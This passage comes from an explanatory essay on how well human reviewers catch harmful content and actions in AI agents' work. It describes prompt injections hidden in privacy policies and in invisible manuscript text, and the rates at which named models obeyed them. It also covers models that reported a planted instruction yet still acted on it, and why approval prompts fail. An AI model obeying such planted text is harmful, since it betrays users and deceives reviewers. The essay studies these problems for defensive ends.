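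The ten Android users who didn't know about the permissions list can't have decided that it wasn't worth reading, so inattention is the better explanation. Three others, who told Felt and colleagues that they used to look at permissions but had stopped, are harder to classify. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning, and one woman had gradually stopped worrying about apps that tracked her location because so many asked to. Users can reasonably learn that a warning on nearly every app means little, but they will then also skip the warning on the rare app that deserves it.

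People also skip text for a reason that has little to do with its length. Obar (2016) told Canada's privacy commissioner that people join a social network to see their friends and treat the policies as an obstacle. One participant wrote that "its a hassle to deal with a massive amount of boring pages". People often hand a task to an agent to avoid reading about it, so a request to read can seem to defeat the purpose.

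### What gets people to read more

Shorter text helps, and the best evidence is a second experiment by Plaut and Bartlett. They invited students to try a music website and analysed the behaviour of 240 of them. Some saw full terms modelled on those of iTunes, while others saw a bullet-point version with a link to the full text. Just before the terms, the site displayed one of six notes. A note that these terms differed from those of other sites added about 62 seconds of reading to the full version. A note that users could change the terms added 24 seconds, and one that the terms were relevant to them added 14. A note that most people read the terms made no clear difference.

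The extra reading did little for understanding. On a quiz about the terms, students who had seen the full version averaged 57.2%, with only small differences depending on which note came first. Those who had seen the short version averaged 69.3%. Random guessing would score about 43%, so if students guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about a quarter of the answers after the full version and nearly half after the short one. Ten of the 13 students who refused the terms had seen the short version, which suggests that some people act on what they read, though the sample is small. The short version's bullet points could help only with terms that their author had chosen to include.

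Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment in which Steinfeld showed participants a 451-word privacy statement. The participants looked at it for close to a minute, about half the time they would have needed to read it. Almost 80% of another group, which got only a link, never opened the statement. So putting the text on the screen gets many more people to look at it, but they still seem to read only part of it, even when it is short.

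There is weaker evidence on whether people read more when the stakes are higher. In a survey of 92 law students that Bakos and colleagues cite, 4% said they generally read online contracts, but almost 60% said they would read one depending on the seller, the price or the term involved. In records of actual browsing, shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licences of expensive products, free products and little-known companies. Among people who had already started to pay, though, those facing higher prices read less. Bakos and colleagues suggest that these buyers may already have committed themselves. An overseer who sees an approval prompt near the end of a long task may be in a similar position, but the result comes from only five or six readers, so it is a weak basis for a prediction.

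None of these studies tests whether people read more after a bad experience. Plaut and Bartlett asked students how often they had come across click-through agreements, and found no connection with reading. The Android users who had stopped looking suggest that people pay less attention after a long run without obvious harm, but that study did not observe anyone experiencing such harm.

### Investors and the changed paragraph

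Investors have a better reason to read than someone joining a social network, because overlooking a sentence can cost them money. Listed American companies file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the financial regulator, and most start from the previous year's text. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' successive filings from 1995 to 2014 to measure how much the text had changed. Buying shares in companies whose filings had changed little and betting against those whose filings had changed a lot earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, more than the strategy's risk would explain.

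That is the most favourable figure. *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives 0.34% to 0.58% a month when larger companies count for more, or about 4% to 7% a year. Even the lower figure is a large return to miss when the information is public.

The timing of the price movements suggests that investors weren't paying attention. They had a reason to read the changes, which predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. If enough of them had done so on the day of filing, prices should have moved that day, but they didn't. Prices moved later, when news or earnings revealed what investors could have inferred from the changed text. Cohen and colleagues inferred inattention from prices and didn't observe anyone reading, so some investors may have noticed a change without being willing to bet on it.

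Length probably contributed, since by 2014 these reports were more than six times as long as in 1995, but repetition may have mattered more. A reader who has seen nearly the same paragraph for ten years has good reason to skip it in the eleventh, so a small change is easy to miss. Agents also load much the same project instructions and tool descriptions every day. An overseer who checked those files in January has little reason to read them again in June, even though someone could have changed a line since. A simple comparison of the two versions would show the change in seconds, with far less effort than rereading the file.

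### Whether a few careful readers can protect everyone

Perhaps most people don't need to read the terms of a contract, as long as enough others do. According to the *informed-minority argument*, which Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde set out in 1979, a seller in a competitive market who offers bad terms will lose the customers who read them. If there are enough of those customers, the seller does better by offering fair terms. Because the seller can't tell who reads, everyone gets the fair terms. Judges and legal scholars have used this argument to resist closer regulation of standard contracts.

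The argument depends on how many readers there are. Suppose a program sells for a price *p* and an extra copy costs nothing to produce, but fair terms cost the seller 0.2*p* per sale. A share *α* of shoppers read the terms and walk away if they are bad, and everyone else buys. The seller earns 0.8*p* per shopper with fair terms and (1 − *α*)*p* with bad ones, so fair terms pay only if

0.8*p* > (1 − *α*)*p*, which means *α* > 0.2.

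Bakos and colleagues base the 20% cost on what software companies charge for a year of maintenance and support, one of the more expensive terms a licence can include. At least a fifth of shoppers would then have to read the licence for a seller to have reason to offer that term. The researchers observed around 0.1% doing so, a 200th of the share needed. With so few readers, a seller would improve a term only if doing so cost less than about a thousandth of the price.

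Other scholars doubt that readers keep sellers honest, even where more people read. Victor Goldberg points out that a seller may gain more by exploiting the non-readers than it loses when the readers leave. Clayton Gillette adds that readers may want different terms than non-readers do. Marotta-Wurgler told The Law School Magazine of New York University that, in a comparison of more than 500 software contracts, those that buyers could see only after paying were no worse than those they could see beforehand. If readers were keeping sellers honest, the contracts available before purchase should have been better.

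Yet not all software licences sink to the legal minimum, so something else may restrain sellers. A likely candidate is reputation, which can work with very few readers. In February 2009, a consumer website noticed that Facebook had changed its terms to keep rights over material that users had deleted. News organisations picked up the story, more than 38,000 users joined a protest group, and Facebook reversed the change. One reader with a large audience achieved what would otherwise have required a fifth of all shoppers to walk away. Felt and colleagues thought app reviews might work in the same way. Only a fifth of their laboratory participants both knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, but 22 of the 25 read other users' reviews before installing an app.

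This second version of the argument, in which one reader warns the others, carries over to some of what agents read. Suppose that *N* people run agents that all load the same manual for a popular piece of software, and that the manual contains one bad instruction. Borrow the shoppers' habits, so that one person in 1,000 opens the manual and that person reads a random 5% of it. Each person then has a 0.00005 chance of seeing the bad instruction, and the probability that at least one of them sees it is

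1 − (1 − 0.00005)ᴺ.

The chance that at least one user sees the instruction is about 5% with 1,000 users and over 99% with 100,000. That person still has to recognise it as a problem and report it, and the publisher has to correct it. Until then, every agent that loads the manual is exposed. The wait can be long. When the software company PC Pitstop hid an offer of a $1,000 prize in its licence, four months passed before anyone claimed it, according to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*.

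When only one agent sees a page, *N* is 1 and the protection disappears, because nobody else will come across the passage and report it. Much of what an agent reads is like this, including private emails, error logs, and search results put together for a single query.

A hotel's web page falls somewhere in between. Many people visit it, so one of them may well complain about an unfair cancellation rule in the fine print. But the contract argument assumed that the seller couldn't tell readers from non-readers, and the owner of a website often can. The owner can hide text where software will find it and people won't, or send one version of the page to ordinary browsers and another to visitors that look like agents. An attacker can use either method to show a harmless page to the careful readers who might otherwise complain.

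### When reading is someone's job

The shoppers and students in these studies had no duty to anyone else to read. An employer can make reading part of a job, set aside paid time for it, and choose someone who knows the subject, so the share of professional reviewers who read is almost certainly far higher than one or two in 1,000. An overseer can also usually correct the agent's work, whereas a consumer normally has to accept a contract or go without. In the music-site experiment, students read for longer when they could change the terms, so overseers with real control may take more interest in what they are shown.

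Many overseers don't have that kind of job. Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday is much more like the shopper, and may be more inclined to skip the reading, since the agent was supposed to save time. Programmers who supervise coding agents fall in between, since their employers usually pay them to produce software and they read the agent's record in whatever time is left.

Paying reviewers may not be enough either. Professional investors had both a salary and a chance of profit, yet the market as a whole still overlooked changes in company filings. Even a conscientious reviewer has to choose what to skip unless the employer also pays for the hours it takes to read the full record.

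## What a person could miss even after reading every page

If an employer pays for the hours needed to read the whole 150,000-word record, the reviewer looks at every passage it displays. Assuming the reviewer still recognises 60% of harmful passages and acts on 90% of those, the catch rate rises from under 3% to 54%. But for some of the text that agents take in, the true recognition rate is close to zero, however long the reviewer spends reading.

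### Fine print on a booking page

A *planted instruction* is text that someone places in material an agent will read to redirect the agent. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents follow such instructions in fine print. They took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, including those of airlines, car rental companies and health services, and made six altered versions of the page for each task, 234 in all. On 39 of these pages, a privacy policy popped up with a harmful instruction in its text. The other alterations included a form field for irrelevant personal details and a paid membership selected by default.

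Six agents tried every page. Each had a fictional person's details, including a credit score and a health insurance number, and a reminder to protect that person's privacy. The researchers also recruited 39 people online, gave them the same fictional details and asked each to do six of the altered tasks. These are the results for the 39 pages with fine print:

| | Harmful instruction worked | Task completed |
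|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 | 59% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 74% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 18% | 49% |
| People | 90% | 100% |

The first column means that an agent carried out the instruction, or that a person accepted the policy and then entered details the task didn't call for. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy. Operator did best partly because it stopped or asked for confirmation whenever it met sensitive information. It did this even when the task required the information, so it finished fewer than half the tasks.

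Chen and colleagues explain the failures of people and agents differently. They say people look at buttons and checkboxes and skip the policy, while agents give all the text on a page about the same weight, so an instruction deep in a policy counts as much as a heading. The experiment doesn't test this account, because it didn't vary how prominent the instruction was. The researchers also point out that the policies gave plausible reasons for wanting the data, such as verifying the user's identity. The results give this second explanation some support. When a form field asked for irrelevant details with no policy to justify it, five of the six agents supplied them in only 8% to 26% of cases. If agents treated all text alike, this request should have worked about as well as the instruction in the policy.

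The same form field shows that people can read a request without recognising it as a problem. It wasn't in fine print, and people must have looked at it to fill it in, yet 74% of them entered the irrelevant details. Participants may have been less careful than usual because the details were invented and they may have assumed that every box needed filling. They were also doing the tasks themselves, so researchers have had to run separate experiments to learn what people notice when they supervise an agent on manipulative pages.

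The paper gives two figures for the share of people who left the preset paid membership switched on, 35.9% in the text and 76.9% in the results table. Agents left it on in 74% to 100% of cases, so the paper's claim that people are much warier of preset options than agents holds only if the lower figure is correct. The paper also gives two figures, 66.7% and 69.2%, for the share of people who gave in to emotional wording that pushed the membership, but this difference doesn't change the conclusion because hardly any agents gave in.

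The models date from May 2024 to March 2025, and their makers have replaced them several times since. Apart from 2026 evaluations of coding agents, some of the most useful evidence on newer models comes from scientific publishing, where people often can't see the planted text.

### Text that the page doesn't show

A document file can contain text that software reads but a person looking at the page can't see. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 papers with hidden instructions in July 2025 on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. The instructions told any AI system reviewing the paper to praise it or recommend acceptance. Three of the papers listed which strengths to stress and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin treats 18 as a lower bound, because authors could have removed the text before posting. Some authors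 defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules, but Lin argues that a trap doesn't need to ask for a good review.

A person who reads every word of a paper will still miss an instruction written in invisible text, but that instruction can greatly change an AI model's review. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) had three small commercial models review versions of a urology paper, some with deliberate flaws. Hidden praise raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance from 0% to nearly 100% and cut the share that identified all the flaws from 18.9% to 8.5%. An editor who relied on the AI review would get a wrong verdict and lose some of the criticism that might have exposed it.

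Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested four models from 2025 or earlier on 180 medical manuscripts. They hid text that asked for the opposite of each model's first recommendation, and the models reversed their recommendations in 84.4% of cases. Each model reviewed each manuscript only once per condition, so chance could explain some of the reversals, but not most of them, because without hidden text the models recommended accepting between 82% and 98% of the papers.

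Warning the models to disregard such text reduced the reversals only to 76.8%. DeepSeek-V3 reported the hidden text in 61% of the manuscripts and still changed its recommendation in 99% of them. Claude Opus 4 reported it in nearly all and changed its recommendation in 39%. So an overseer can't assume that a model ignored a planted instruction just because the model reported it.

Some newer models also follow hidden text. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, tested frontier models shortly before the 2026 submission deadline. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models followed hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. But the organisers asked only for two harmless phrases in the review, so the models had little reason to refuse. A request to do damage might succeed less often. An August 2026 report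 on hidden prompts in court filings, on Techdirt's *prompt injection* page, describes lawyers' tests in which some models quickly pointed out the hidden text and others didn't.

In 2025, the machine learning conference ICML declared on its *Publication Ethics* page that hiding a prompt in a paper to get a favourable review is misconduct. The organisers had found a handful of accepted papers with such prompts, but didn't reject them because the meeting was about a week away. The following year, they put hidden text into every submission to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. Agarwal and colleagues report that this identified 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. Someone checked each flagged review by hand, and the conference then rejected 497 papers whose authors included an offending reviewer.

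NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used a similar method in 2026, and one reviewer's experience shows that a person may see hidden text and still be wrong about who wrote it. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he had converted papers to Word files, which made some of the prompts visible. He recognised them as instructions to an AI system, assumed that the first paper's authors had planted them, and rejected the paper. He withdrew that judgement after finding prompts in a second paper and reading other reviewers' posts.

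Simple software can find text that no reader can see. Lin found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers in July 2025, but in November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis confirmed that it had retracted a paper containing one, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found another in a figure in a preprint by searching the file for the word "Ignore" and zooming in on the result. For a more general check, Lin recommends that journals compare the text stored in a file with the text that software can recognise in a picture of the page, looking for large differences.

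### Text written to please a machine

Neither check would find anything wrong with a paper whose author had reworded the abstract to appeal to an AI reviewer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tried this on newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini, without changing the science or hiding anything. When an AI review had first suggested rejection, the rewording succeeded more than half the time, and it also raised the scores for soundness and significance. The new abstract looks like ordinary polishing, so an editor who examined what the AI had read wouldn't notice the problem. The editor could still protect the decision by judging the research independently.

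*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes controlled tests in which AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to papers that agents had written without running any real experiments. A human expert might well spot missing or impossible results, but would have to look beyond the fluent writing and ask for the data.

Companies were adapting their writing to machine readers well before today's agents existed. Cao, Jiang and colleagues studied the filings of listed American companies in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023). They used automated downloads of a company's filings, and the share of its stock held by investors who use AI, to estimate how many of its readers were machines. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could process more easily, and they avoided words that algorithms count as negative.

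Companies with many machine readers might use fewer negative words simply because they have better news to report, so the timing matters. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in finance, which gave software a new way to score a filing's tone. After that, these companies used fewer of the listed words, relative to words that only dictionaries for human readers class as negative. The effect was stronger among companies that needed outside finance. Cao and colleagues' 2020 working paper adds that voice-analysis software rated executives at companies with many machine readers as sounding more positive and excited.

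A person who reads a single company filing may find every sentence accurate and still miss that the company avoided negative words. The pattern shows up only when someone compares word choices across many companies and years. An agent that summarises the filing for an investor could pass on the brighter tone, and the investor could check the summary against the original without finding a mistake.

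### Reading that shifts a model's answers

Text can also move a model when nobody wrote it with a machine in mind. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, researchers asked six models 51 political questions, gave them long documents by or about political figures and thinkers, and then asked the questions again. The models changed between 6.7% and 27.2% of their stated positions, usually towards the politics of what they had read. When the models did their own web research, they changed only 1.7% to 10.8%, perhaps because the research software kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents. (The paper's better-known figure of 54.7% for GPT-5 comes from debates with another model, so it doesn't measure the effect of reading.)

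A model can answer the same question somewhat differently each time, so random variation probably explains some of these changes. But the changes tend to be towards the source's politics, which suggests that random variation doesn't explain all of them.

The researchers also tested what the models would do, for instance by having them choose between tools that implied different political positions. After its own research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its choices. An overseer who asked whether the research had changed the model's mind could therefore get a reassuring answer that didn't match its actions.

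To find out which sentences were responsible, the researchers took a smaller set of ten questions and six documents and blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each question. This did not consistently reduce how often answers changed. After reading the conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers, whether the researchers blanked out 10 sentences or 200. Because they selected sentences by similarity in meaning, they may have left relevant arguments in place. But if the result holds, a reviewer who crossed out every sentence about gun control might not prevent a change in the model's position on gun control.

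### When the text is training data

The examples so far all involve text that a model reads during a task. Such text affects the model's work only while it, or notes made from it, remains in the model's input. Training changes the model itself and so affects every later task, and it provides the clearest case of influence that a reader can't see.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers. The numbers never mentioned cats, and a person could read every one of them and find nothing to object to, but the student sometimes picked up the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal or answering with a pun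 on purring. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a smaller open model.

It is uncertain how widely this applies. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The paper concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it carries out this kind of training, so its explanation may not cover the OpenAI results. The experiments matter to a developer who trains a new model on an older one's output and relies on people to screen that output by reading it. They give no reason to expect an agent to acquire a preference just by reading a file.

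### What to read for and what to test

A careful reader can catch a harm that is visible in a particular passage if they know enough to recognise it. For example, they could notice that a privacy policy demands a credit score for a flight booking, or that a cheap fare's luggage rule is a problem if they know the traveller has a suitcase. Finding hidden text requires software that examines the file. If the harm comes from the combined effect of everything the model read, or from its training, somebody has to test how the model behaves.

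For the choice between a gas boiler and a heat pump, such a test means running the agent many times with the forty pages that lean towards heat pumps and many times with a more balanced set. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the agent recommends a heat pump after the balanced pages, and *p*₁ the probability after the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of runs needed with each set is about

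*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

If the slanted pages raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, 36 runs with each set are enough. If they raise it only to 0.65, the test needs 167 runs with each set. The result also depends on someone's judgement that the second set of pages is balanced.

A developer can run an agent 334 times, but only on questions chosen in advance. A homeowner who wants advice about one boiler won't do that, and their agent may read a set of pages that no developer has tested.

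## Whether people catch a harmful action when asked to approve it

A person can judge an agent's actions without reading everything the agent reads. A planted instruction on a hotel page does no damage until the agent sends the email or makes the booking that the instruction calls for, so a user who refuses that action is safe without having seen the page. There are also far fewer actions to check than there is text to read. The average request that Zhu and colleagues logged brought in roughly 11,000 tokens of new text but led to only about eleven tool calls, each of which a user could in principle look at.

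### What an approval prompt leaves out

Anthropic's documentation shows a typical approval prompt from Claude Code. It has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), followed by a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer no or yes, and a yes can also stop further prompts for similar commands or hand later approvals to an automated check.

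The approval prompt doesn't include the text that led the agent to propose the command. In Manual mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends to people who want to review every action, the agent still reads files without asking. It can therefore read a file with a planted instruction before the user sees any prompt, and the user's first chance to object comes when the agent tries to act on that instruction. Practitioners seem comfortable with this kind of access. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests, and 98.1% of the 107 who answered were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds.

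Seeing the command may not be enough to catch a harmful action either, because someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do to the files.

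An action can be fully visible and still look harmless because the harm lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a user who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

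Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing history matters by having 80 volunteers each decide whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
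| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Even with the barest prompt, people stopped harmful actions far more often than harmless ones. They did much better with the full log. The difference between the last two rows of the table could be due to chance. The log also made each decision slower and more demanding. For someone who gets 120 prompts a day, it would raise daily review time from 33 minutes to 77, and at the rates in the table that person would refuse about 15 harmless actions a day.

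The volunteers also had good reason to stay alert, because half of the requests were harmful. Someone who uses an agent at work may go weeks without seeing a harmful request.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic tested something closer to that situation in an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

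Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve a dangerous command. Claude Code's automated check, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

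Testers rarely caught harmful commands that the automated check missed. They refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, so adding them as a second line of review would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. The check, by contrast, blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. Testers refused nearly 15% of the commands the check blocked, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

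Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which we would need to know to judge whether their review was meaningful. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Suppose the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, *f*. Their refusal rate for dangerous commands, *h*, then gives the probability *c* that a tester recognised the danger and acted on it:

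*c* = (*h* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

This comes to 0.11 overall, 0.14 early in a session and 0.02 after 50 prompts. By that point, only about one tester in fifty would have refused the command because it was dangerous. These figures are rough because the 3% comes from different people doing different work.

The experiment may make people look more careless than they are, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone whose own files were at risk might look harder. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the task was about as easy as this kind of review gets, because the whole danger was visible in the prompt. Catch rates would probably be lower if people had to open a script or remember where report.csv came from.

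Part of the fall from 17% to 5% could come from differences between testers rather than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who click through prompts fastest are more likely to reach the fiftieth.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default. Simon Willison, a programmer who has predicted a disaster in coding-agent security, still found the basic point about people convincing. He has doubts about the automated check, which missed 11% of the commands.

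### Prompts approved and plans rejected

Anthropic's usage records are consistent with the experiment. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in an earlier article. The usual explanation is *approval fatigue*, in which people get so used to prompts that they approve them without looking. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

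A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if one in a thousand were harmful. The 97% approval rate is worrying mainly because the experiment suggests that people approve dangerous commands at nearly the same rate as safe ones. That figure also covers only the prompts that people still see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used a mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off.

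Practitioners describe themselves as more careful than this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Users respond very differently to plans, which Claude Code can draw up for approval before it edits anything. They reject 39% of them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, because approving a plan is a single decision about a large piece of work, and the plan usually arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. In the same survey, 76.6% of people also said they check higher-stakes requests more carefully, meaning those to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

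However, people could review plans and commands with equal care and still produce the same gap if plans need changing more often. For example, a developer may reject a plan because they prefer a different software library, which prevents no harm. Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive, because the agent hasn't started the work and can revise the plan, whereas refusing a command without a comment usually stops the agent. And people who ask for a plan have already chosen to review one. Anthropic could separate these explanations by putting a dangerous step into some plans, as it did with commands, and counting how many people object, but it reports no such test.

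Even a careful review of a plan can miss a harmful action, because the agent keeps reading after the user has approved the plan. If the agent opens the hotel page at step twelve, an instruction planted on that page can't have been in the plan. One remedy is to ask the user to confirm again at a few well-chosen points during the task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested this with 48 people. Intermediate confirmations cut the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them, but these results don't measure how many harmful actions people caught.

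### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Approval prompts present one action at a time. Some agents also let the user watch them work, which should supply some of the missing context. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with 22 people and 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a preselected option to share data or a confusingly worded checkbox. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising OpenAI's Operator. To supervise, participants watched a recording of the agent at work, which they could pause. They signaled approval by letting it continue, or disagreement by skipping the task.

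According to the paper's text, supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table of results shows an improvement in ten and a decline in two. The other four showed no difference, as everyone avoided the trick either way. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person can change a result by about nine percentage points.

Some of the improvement must be due to the agent. Tang and colleagues had already run Operator on the same websites without a supervisor. It avoided the manipulation on 11 of them and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Averaging their results for these two groups of tasks shows where the supervisors made a difference:

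| Share of attempts that avoided the manipulation | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 tasks | 72% | 85% |
| 11 tasks where Operator had avoided it unaided | 90% | 98% |
| 5 tasks where Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

On the 11 tasks, the supervisor mostly had to leave the agent alone. The other five come closer to testing human judgement. People did better on those five when supervising the agent than when working alone, but as supervisors they still fell for the manipulation nearly half the time.

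Participants often succeeded by being cautious in general. Many ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided a trick they hadn't noticed. This habit is sensible, but every website in the study was manipulative, so the results don't show how often the same people would have stopped an agent on an honest website.

Supervision also had drawbacks. When asked after each task whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants said no 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen, which Tang and colleagues call *attentional tunnelling*. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and 13 had to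 guess why it had made a choice. Participants also felt less in control, and many wanted to make purchases and other important choices themselves.

This narrowing of attention resembles *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of looking for evidence oneself. An approval prompt encourages the same habit, since it presents a ready-made action to approve or reject. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews older research on automation, which found that people monitor a system less closely when it is reliable. Together, these tendencies could explain why the volunteers who expected trouble stopped 45% of harmful requests with a bare prompt, while Anthropic's testers, who had seen a run of ordinary commands, stopped 13.6%. The two studies used different people and tasks, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

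### Training, rotation and fewer prompts

Supporters of human review can reply that all these people were untrained, tired or overwhelmed, and that employers can fix each of those problems.

Rotating reviewers is the easiest option to assess. If an employer replaced reviewers so often that they were always as fresh as a tester early in a session, they would stop 17% of dangerous commands, assuming Anthropic's figures carry over. Each new reviewer would also have to learn what the task is about before they could tell whether an action belongs in it.

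The evidence for training is better. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code had a silent defect: it passed the supplied tests but broke one of the requirements. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% in those tasks to 51.4% in the last three.

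Participants did some extra checking on about 91% of these tasks in both rounds, but in the second round more of their checks addressed what the code was supposed to do. Every group saw its results before the second round, so practice alone may explain part of the gain. Still, the gain suggests that people learn from being told what they missed. Employers could arrange this feedback by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose.

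Human review may be of limited help. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, and nobody will spend ten minutes on each of a hundred prompts. They were also poor judges of their own success, rating their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong. Alertness may fade quickly, too. Right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, they fixed 12 of 24 silent defects. After one correct task in between, they fixed one of 11, though only six people were in that group.

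General expertise doesn't reliably help. Advanced programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, found that technical professionals had no such advantage when an attacker had redirected their agents. When the only protection was a notice at the start, 6.8% of them noticed anything odd, compared with 9.6% of other users. More than 90% of the participants who became aware of the risk said the experience had made them more cautious, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether they then caught more attacks.

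The remaining option is to prompt people less often. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents tend to offer automated judgement as the only alternative to constant requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared both approaches with letting users write their own rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

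One group approved or refused all 18 actions and stopped 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group stopped 53.9% of the unrequested actions, even though it saw just over half as many prompts and should have refused most of them. People in the third group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and saw about 11 prompts each, but they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about and stopped only about 40% of them overall.

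Eighteen prompts in a session of about eleven minutes are too few to tire anyone, so Yan's study can't show what would happen if a developer's prompts fell from hundreds a day to ten. But it suggests that fatigue isn't the only problem. Even in the group that judged every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 35% let it read their bank transactions to help with a travel budget. These actions could seem helpful, but they weren't part of the task.

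## Whether a summary carries what matters

A full log helped the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study but more than doubled the time each decision took. A summary seems to offer the history with much less reading, since an overseer can read a 500-word account of a 150,000-word record in about two minutes.

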